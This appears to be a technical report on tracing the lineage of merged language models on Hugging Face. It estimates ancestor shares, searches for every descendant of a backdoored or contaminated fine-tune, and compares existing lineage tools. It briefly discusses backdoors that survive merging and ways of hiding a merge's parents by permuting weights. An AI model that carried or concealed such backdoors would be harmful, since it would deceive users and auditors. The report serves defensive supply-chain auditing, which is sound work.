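The AlphaMonarch result follows from the arithmetic of merging models that are themselves merges. In the example family, M3 is half M1 and half M2, which makes it ⅜ F1, ⅜ F2 and ¼ F3. Merging the three fine-tunes directly in those proportions would give the same weights, apart from rounding. A fit with M1 and M2 as candidates gives ½ and ½, while a fit with the three fine-tunes gives ⅜, ⅜ and ¼. If all five models are candidates, infinitely many recipes fit exactly, because M1 is itself an average of F1 and F2.

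The weights of a linear merge can therefore reveal each ancestor's share but not the order of the merges. The share of 0.375 is usually more useful for tracing a flaw in F1, but estimating it still requires a complete list of ancestors. AlphaMonarch's estimate of 0.44 is higher than any mixing weight in Monarch's recipe, so it can't be trusted as a share either. The similarity between two of Monarch's parents may have contributed to the error.

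### Finding the candidates

The tool's reference database contains only 37 base models, so users have to name the fine-tunes that might be parents. Its automatic scan flags a model as a likely merge only if the model matches bases from two different families. Parents normally share a base, so the scan misses the typical case. It identified AlphaMonarch's family but didn't flag the model as a probable merge, although AlphaMonarch's parent, Monarch, combines three fine-tunes.

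*modelDNA* describes automatic suggestions as a planned feature. In principle, the tool could compare an undocumented merge with stored samples of every model in a family. Horwitz and colleagues counted about 17,500 models in the family around Mistral 7B, and sampling all of them at two minutes each would take one computer about 24 days.

Deleted parents are a bigger obstacle, since nobody can sample a model that is no longer available. But a compressed fingerprint takes up only about 1.5 megabytes, so an archive could keep one for every model without using much storage. If somebody had sampled Marcoroni-7B-v3 before its developers deleted it, the tool could still test whether other models contain it.

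The method does not yet work on passthrough merges. The tool matches layer 10 of one model with layer 10 of another, and after copied layers are stacked, the layers no longer line up. It rejects such merges instead of returning a wrong recipe. Its scan also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers enlarged a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

An author who wants to hide a merge's parents could also reorder or rotate the weights without changing what the model does, which defeats direct comparisons. The tool also records each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs and don't change under such rearrangements. They may still reveal the family, but the mixing calculation needs the weights to be in matching positions.

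### Other methods that look for several parents

*AttnDiff* (2026) and *FNF* (2026) compare what happens inside models while they process text. *AttnDiff* uses attention patterns, and *FNF* uses the activity of groups of units that work together. Both papers tested their methods on merges of the Japanese fine-tune Shisa-gamma and the math models WizardMath and Abel. *FNF*'s example was the merge EvoLLM-JP-7B.

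| Parent | Cosine of the weights with the merge | *AttnDiff* score |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa-gamma-7b-v1 | 0.9992 | 0.9726 |
| WizardMath-7b-1.1 | 0.9990 | 0.9561 |
| Abel-7b-002 | 0.9989 | 0.9996 |

*AttnDiff* counts its result on a three-parent merge as a success because all three parents score at least 0.95. But plain cosine similarity gives them even higher scores on average, and it would also give high scores to almost any other fine-tune in the family. To identify the parents, a method also has to give lower scores to siblings that weren't in the merge. *FNF* also reports strong matches with all three parents. Neither method estimates mixing weights, so their results can support a suspicion about a particular parent but can't replace a declared recipe.

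Behavioral methods are more useful where the weights contain no evidence of a parent, as in distillation, which passes on outputs instead of weights. FuseLLM-7B, for example, combines Llama 2 7B with OpenLLaMA and MPT through their outputs. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and 0 with MPT. *AttnDiff* gave OpenLLaMA and MPT scores of about 0.8. Interpreting those scores would require knowing what unrelated models get.

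Other researchers have tested some of the ideas behind *modelDNA*, though apparently not its recovery of recipes. Li and colleagues found nearly perpendicular task vectors, which supports *modelDNA*'s central assumption. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested another of its signals, the pattern of standard deviations from layer to layer. Models with a shared base scored high, as expected. But the scores of independently trained models overlapped with those of different-sized models from the same series, so a moderately high score is ambiguous.

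### The cost of a false match

In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer patterns of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. The analysis later disappeared from its public repository, and no neutral party could repeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite this dispute as a reason for publishing their data and code. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with an origin. It never treats a failure to declare a parent as a false declaration.

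They tested how well the tool identifies base models on 15 models whose publishers had documented their origins. It chose the correct base for all 13 models that counted toward the score and made no false match in 107 comparisons with the wrong base. With so few comparisons, the actual rate of false matches could still be nearly 3 percent. Even if the rate were 1 percent and the errors were independent, comparing a model with all 37 reference bases would produce at least one false match about 31 percent of the time.

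## Finding every descendant of a flawed ancestor

When someone finds a backdoor in F1, the flawed fine-tune in the example family, the users of every model built on F1 need to know. A descendant query takes one model and returns all the models derived from it, directly or through others. Model cards on the Hub list a model's parents but not its children, because F1's author can't know who will merge F1 later. The query therefore has to search the parents declared by all the other models.

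### The search step by step

1. Collect the parent list of every model.
2. Reverse the lists, so that each model has a list of its children.
3. Put the flawed model in a set of visited models and in a queue.
4. Take the next model from the queue and look up its children, whatever the type of derivation. Add each child that isn't in the visited set to both the set and the queue.
5. Repeat step 4 until the queue is empty. The visited models, apart from the starting one, are the descendants.

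In the example family, M1 has parents F1 and F2, M2 has parents M1 and F3, and M3 has parents M1 and M2. The table shows a search that starts from F1.

| Model taken from the queue | Its children | New models |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | M1 | M1 |
| M1 | M2, M3 | M2, M3 |
| M2 | M3 | none |
| M3 | none | none |

The search returns M1, M2 and M3. It reaches M3 twice, but the visited set keeps it from queuing M3 again. Without that set, the program would produce four entries, one for each path from F1, because two paths lead to M3. In the longer chain, where each merge averages the previous two, it would produce 17,710 entries for 20 merges.

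The search looks up each model and each edge once. The graph by Wei and colleagues has about 685,000 models and about as many edges, so an ordinary computer can search it in seconds. Collecting the parent lists takes longer. Laufer and colleagues had to collect the Hub's records in batches of 1,000 models, although their metadata for 1.86 million models is only about 500 megabytes without the model cards. The public table behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) lists each model's declared parents and the type of relationship, so anyone can reverse the parent lists without collecting them again.

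A search can also start from several models at once, if all of them go into the queue in step 3. This suits test-data contamination, which often comes from a dataset. Hugging Face lets users filter models by the training datasets their authors declare, which gives a list of starting models. Someone still has to check that list, because a dataset's name isn't proof that a model saw the contaminated copy, as the false alarm about SOLAR showed.

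### Following every type of derivation

A flaw in the weights can pass through a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy, and it is also present when someone runs an adapter on top of the flawed model. The search should therefore follow an edge even if its type is missing. Ajibode and colleagues found that authors had left the reuse method blank for more than half of 317,133 language models. A search that followed only edges labeled "merge" or "finetune" would stop at these models.

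Labels can also be wrong. Snider and Virgil, in *docs*, corrected the card of a fine-tuned model based on Google's Gemma 4, which they had labeled as a quantized copy. Quantized copies rarely have children, so a program might reasonably not search for their descendants and would then miss any models built on this one. The Model Atlas table has eleven values in its relationship column, while the Hub's documentation describes four types. A program that recognizes only those four could lose edges without warning.

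An author can use the Hub's "new_version" field to point from an old model to its replacement, and the Hub then shows a link on the old model's page. This isn't evidence of descent, because the author may have trained the replacement from the base model again. The field is also of little use for warning people. If F1's author used it to announce a repaired version, the link would appear on F1's page but not on M1's.

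### How a search misses descendants

A program that keeps only one parent for each merge finds no descendants of F1 if it kept F2 as the parent of M1. This happens in four of the eight ways to choose one parent for each of the three merges.

If the program keeps one parent of each merge, chosen at random with a probability equal to its mixing weight, the chance that a search from F1 finds a merge equals F1's ancestor share in that merge. This is 50 percent for M1, 25 percent for M2 and 37.5 percent for M3. Always keeping the parent with the largest weight doesn't help, because a search from a parent that supplied 40 percent of a two-parent merge would never find that merge.

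A limit on the number of steps also hides descendants. With a limit of one step, the search from F1 finds only M1. In the longer chain, the shortest path from F1 to M20 has eleven steps, so a search with a limit of ten finds M19 but not M20. Some lineages on the Hub are nearly 40 generations deep.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* presents ModSleuth, a program that traces the models and datasets behind four language model releases. It uses an AI agent to read papers, model cards and code. It confirmed 484 direct dependencies, and 1,060 when it went on to the dependencies of those dependencies, so a search that stopped at the first step would have missed many. The proportion missed may be different for merges, because ModSleuth searches upward, from a model to its sources, and most of what it finds is training data.

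A depth-first search with a step limit can miss models within that limit, because it follows one chain as far as it can before trying another. With a limit of three steps, it might go from F1 to M1, M2 and M3, mark M3 as visited and stop there. When it later comes to M3 directly from M1, it skips M3 as already visited and never looks up M3's child M5, even though the path F1, M1, M3, M5 has only three steps. The queue in the procedure above avoids this because it reaches every model by a shortest path.

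The damage from a missing declaration depends on where it is. The table shows how one missing edge affects the search from F1 and the ancestor share that a program would calculate for M3.

| Missing edge | Models the search misses | Calculated share of F1 in M3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.375 |
| F1 to M1 | M1, M2, M3 | 0 |
| M1 to M2 | M2 | 0.25 |
| M1 to M3 | None | 0.125 |
| M2 to M3 | None | 0.25 |

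The other five edges make no difference to a search from F1. The search is unlikely to miss M3 because two paths lead to it, whereas a single missing edge breaks a chain of fine-tunes. All the paths from F1 go through M1, so M1's declaration of F1 as a parent matters more than all the others. Someone with limited time should first check for undeclared children of the flawed model.

### How many descendants a search would find

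Recall is the fraction of true descendants that a search finds. For a rough estimate, suppose that each merge independently has a 30 percent chance of having a complete parent list and otherwise has none. The search from F1 then has a 30 percent chance of finding M1. It finds M2 only if both M1 and M2 have parent lists, so the chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The chance of finding M3 is also 9 percent, because M3's list includes M1 directly and it doesn't matter whether M2 has a list.

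| Probability that a merge names its parents | M1 | M2 | M3 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 9% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 81% | 84% |

If the probability that a merge's parents are listed is 0.3, the search returns nothing 70 percent of the time. Even if parents were listed for nine in ten merges, it would miss about one descendant in six.

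The value of 0.3 is close to the share of all Hub models with a declared parent, though that share may have been somewhat higher at times. *Base model explorer*, a search page on the Hub, counted 336,632 models with a declared base out of about 887,000, or 38 percent. At that share, average recall would be 22 percent.

Merges could declare their parents more often than this, because mergekit writes the parents into the model card and the share for all models includes those trained from scratch, which have no parents to declare. Declarations are probably not independent either, since one person often makes several merges in a chain. If the same author made M1, M2 and M3 and declared either everything or nothing, the average recall would be 30 percent instead of 16, but the search would still have a 70 percent chance of returning nothing.

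Results may well be worse, because the leaderboard gave authors an incentive to hide merges, some people never upload their intermediate merges, and many chains are longer than the one in the example. Other authors name only some of the parents. If each parent had its own 30 percent chance of being listed, M3's recall would rise slightly, to 10.9 percent, because the search could reach it through either parent. But readers would mistake many incomplete lists for complete ones.

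Combining several records of the same model can raise recall. A program can collect every possible parent named in the metadata, the tags, the mergekit recipe file and the text of the card. Podstawski tested one such combination, which listed the models mentioned in a card's text first, followed by the guesses of a program trained on the structure of the graph. The combination had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.831, compared with 0.549 for the graph program alone. This measure is 1 if the correct base always comes first in the list and 0.5 if it always comes second. Nearly all of his test cases were fine-tunes, so the improvement for merges is unknown. A card can also mention a model only for comparison, so the search should mark edges inferred this way as tentative.

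### Deleted models, loops and unclear names

The program should keep deleted models as nodes, as Horwitz and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. But if M1's author deletes M1, its parent list disappears with its model card, and that list contained the only edge from F1. To keep the edge, the program needs metadata saved before the deletion. Combining the edges from all available snapshots of the Hub is therefore safer than using only the latest one, though this brings back some errors that authors have since corrected.

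A model that names itself as its own base doesn't disrupt the search, because it is already in the visited set, but it does cause problems on the Hub. In *remove base_model*, victor, a member of Hugging Face's staff, asked a developer to delete such an entry because it was "breaking the model tree", the display of a model's relatives on its page. The developer accepted the change. Deleting the entry repairs the display but doesn't supply the missing parent, so the program should treat these models as having no parent list.

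Longer loops can produce wrong results. Suppose F1's author replaces the files at F1's address with a merge that includes M2. If the program has one node per address, it now has a loop from F1 to M1 to M2 and back to F1. The visited set ensures that the search ends, but a search from F1 won't report the new F1, which descends from the old one, because the starting model is already in the set. A search from F3 will wrongly report M1, which it reaches through M2 and F1, although M1 was made from the old F1 and contains nothing of F3.

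Giving each version of a model its own node prevents both mistakes. If a program has only addresses, it can warn the user whenever a search returns to its starting point. Creation dates can help find the edge that runs backward in time, but not for older models. Laufer and colleagues point out that the Hub began recording these dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every earlier model.

Some parent lists give a name that fits several models, such as "roberta-base" without an account. ModSleuth attaches each claim to the most specific identity that the evidence supports. If a paper mentions only "Olmo 3 32B", the program links the claim to that group of models instead of guessing the release. A descendant search can do the same. If a merge's parent list gives only "F1" without an account, the merge would get a tentative link to every model with that name until someone identifies the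 right one.

### Flaws that need two parents

In the merges by Li and colleagues, the unsafe behavior came from a combination of two parents, so a search for this kind of flaw has to find the models that descend from both. The program searches from each parent and keeps only the models that appear in both results. If F1 and F3 were such a pair, the search from F1 would return M1, M2 and M3, and the search from F3 would return M2 and M3, so those two would be the models to test.

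Missing declarations reduce the chance of finding a descendant more here, because both searches have to succeed. If each model still has a 30 percent chance of listing its parents, the chance of finding M3 falls from 9 to 2.7 percent, since M1, M2 and M3 must all have parent lists. A model found by only one search may still descend from both parents, so it is worth testing if its recorded ancestry is incomplete.

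*Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open AI systems for search, proposes representing model training as a directed hypergraph, in which one edge can join several inputs to one result. This would make such combinations easier to see. A single edge would join M1 and F3 to M2, instead of two separate edges, and the merge recipe could be attached to it. The paper suggests using such a graph to trace, for example, all the fine-tunes of one Qwen model. This would require a common machine-readable format and a way to collect records from many research groups. Hugging Face's metadata already contains part of the information, and the paper suggests that an AI agent could add more from the literature.

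### Affected, exposed and unknown models

A plain list of descendants doesn't tell users how worried they should be. It is more useful to sort the models into three groups:

- **Affected:** a test has found the flaw in the model.
- **Exposed:** a path leads from F1 to the model, but no test has found the flaw in it.
- **Unknown:** no path leads from F1 to the model, but a parent list somewhere in its ancestry is missing or incomplete.

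A model belongs to none of these groups if its parent lists are complete back to the base and don't include F1, unless a test finds the flaw in it anyway. That would suggest that one of the lists is wrong or that the flaw also has another source.

The unknown group is needed because a missing edge looks the same as having no ancestor. manlius, who writes about complex systems, makes this point about the Model Atlas, where gaps in the network are not necessarily real breaks in the genealogy. A program can find the unknown models by running the search again from every model that has no parent list and isn't a known pretrained base. For example, if M1's author declared no parents, the search from F1 finds nothing. The second search starts at M1 and reaches M2 and M3, so all three go into the unknown group instead of appearing safe. The second search can't detect a parent list that looks complete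 but leaves out a parent.

Across the whole Hub, the unknown group would be enormous, but most of it has nothing to do with F1. The program can drop models whose architecture rules out a merge with F1, and versions older than F1. It should not require the same number of layers, because layer stacking produces deeper models. People can then compare the remaining models' weights with F1's, using the fitting method in *modelDNA*. A clear match would move a model from unknown to exposed, but a failure to match is weaker evidence because later fine-tuning can hide a merge.

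Ancestor share can help decide which exposed models to test first. For a backdoor in F1, the order would be M1 with a share of 0.5, M3 with 0.375 and M2 with 0.25. The number of users also matters, so it might be better to test a popular M2 before an M1 that hardly anyone has downloaded. If a merge has a parent list but no recipe, its share could be almost anything, so it is safer to test it early. For a weakness in the base model, every descendant has a share of 1, so only the number of users can set the order.

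Some backdoors survived almost intact when the flawed ancestor's share of the merged model was 10 percent, so a low share is not a reason to declare a model safe. A model also stays in the exposed group if a test finds nothing, because the test may have used the wrong trigger, but the record should include the result.

### What the existing tools return

The Hub's own filters find only direct descendants, because the tag on each model names its parent. A filter for F1 therefore returns M1 but not M2 or M3. Hugging Face added two options in May 2026, according to its *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026). One hides all derived models, and the other lists every model of one type, such as adapters. Neither searches for indirect descendants. With the first option, a merge with no declared parents would presumably still be listed as a base model.

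A user can get around the limit by filtering for F1, then for each model returned, and repeating until no new models appear. This takes at least one request per model, and the user has to track which models have already been checked. In *Hub API for model dependencies*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, two people asked for an official way for programs to read the model tree directly. *Base model explorer* also returns the children of a chosen base model, but its figures date from when the Hub was less than half its present size.

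The *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer* goes further by using the same declarations to count each model's direct and indirect children, up to ten steps away. The counts show which models have large families, but they can miss descendants further down a long chain. They also don't identify the models to test, and a reader can't tell from the total whether a merge that descends from the same ancestor by two paths is counted once or twice.

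*Model Family Tree*, a program that Labonne published on the Hub, searches in the opposite direction. The user enters a model, and the program draws its ancestors, colored by license. Its default example is NeuralBeagle14-7B, the last model in the contaminated Mistral 7B chain. This works for checking whether a particular model is exposed. To find all the descendants of F1, however, the user would have to run the program on every model that might descend from F1 and look for F1 in each drawing.

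The code of *Model Family Tree* keeps a visited set but can still lose edges in three ways. It takes the parents from the first source that lists any, so if the metadata lists one parent of a merge and the tags list two, the second parent never appears. The search also stops at any model whose card is missing or has no license entry, so the model's ancestors disappear from the drawing. Finally, the code can't find any parents in the recipe files, which are the last two sources it checks. It looks for a slash in each byte of the downloaded page, but Python treats each byte as a number, which can't contain a slash.

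*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023), a system for managing related models, comes closest to a full descendant search. It lists each model's parents and children, and keeps derivation separate from the links between versions of the same model. Users can go through all of a model's descendants and run the same tests on each one.

MGit can also rebuild the descendants after a repair, if users have recorded how they made each model. It visits a model only after it has visited all of that model's parents. In the example family, it therefore rebuilds M1, then M2, then M3. An ordinary search by number of steps might try to rebuild M3 before M2, because both are children of M1. MGit saves the results as new versions and leaves the old models in place, so users can check the new ones first.

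Hao and colleagues tested its functions on five lineage graphs, one of which has 91 models. Another came from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a central program averages the copies. That graph has 60 models and 95 edges, which fits ten rounds, each with five participants' models and one average. If every round started from the previous average, a flaw in any one of the first five models could spread to 55 of the other 59.

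MGit would need changes before it could trace merges on the Hub. When it builds a graph automatically, it gives each model only one parent, the most similar model. This method placed 22 of 23 language models from the Hub correctly, but it would drop all but one parent of every merge. MGit's command for removing a model also deletes everything below it, so deleting M1 would erase M2 and M3. To add a model, MGit compares it with every model in the graph, which took about 40 seconds for graphs of hundreds of models and would take far longer for a family of thousands.

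Another MGit feature, test bisection, can mislead when models are merged. It searches for the first model in a chain that fails a test by testing a model in the middle and continuing in one half of the chain. This works only if every model after the first failure also fails. In the earlier example, where a backdoor needs a share above 0.3, the backdoor works in M1 and M3 but not in M2. A program that tested M2 first would wrongly identify M3 as the first flawed model.

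The table shows what each tool would return for the example family if all the declarations were complete.

| Tool | Descendants of F1 | Ancestors of M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's model pages and filters | M1 | M1, M2 |
| *Base model explorer* | M1 | none |
| *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer* | a count | none |
| *Model Family Tree* | none | all six, if every card has a license entry |
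| MGit, with all parents entered by hand | M1, M2, M3 | all six |
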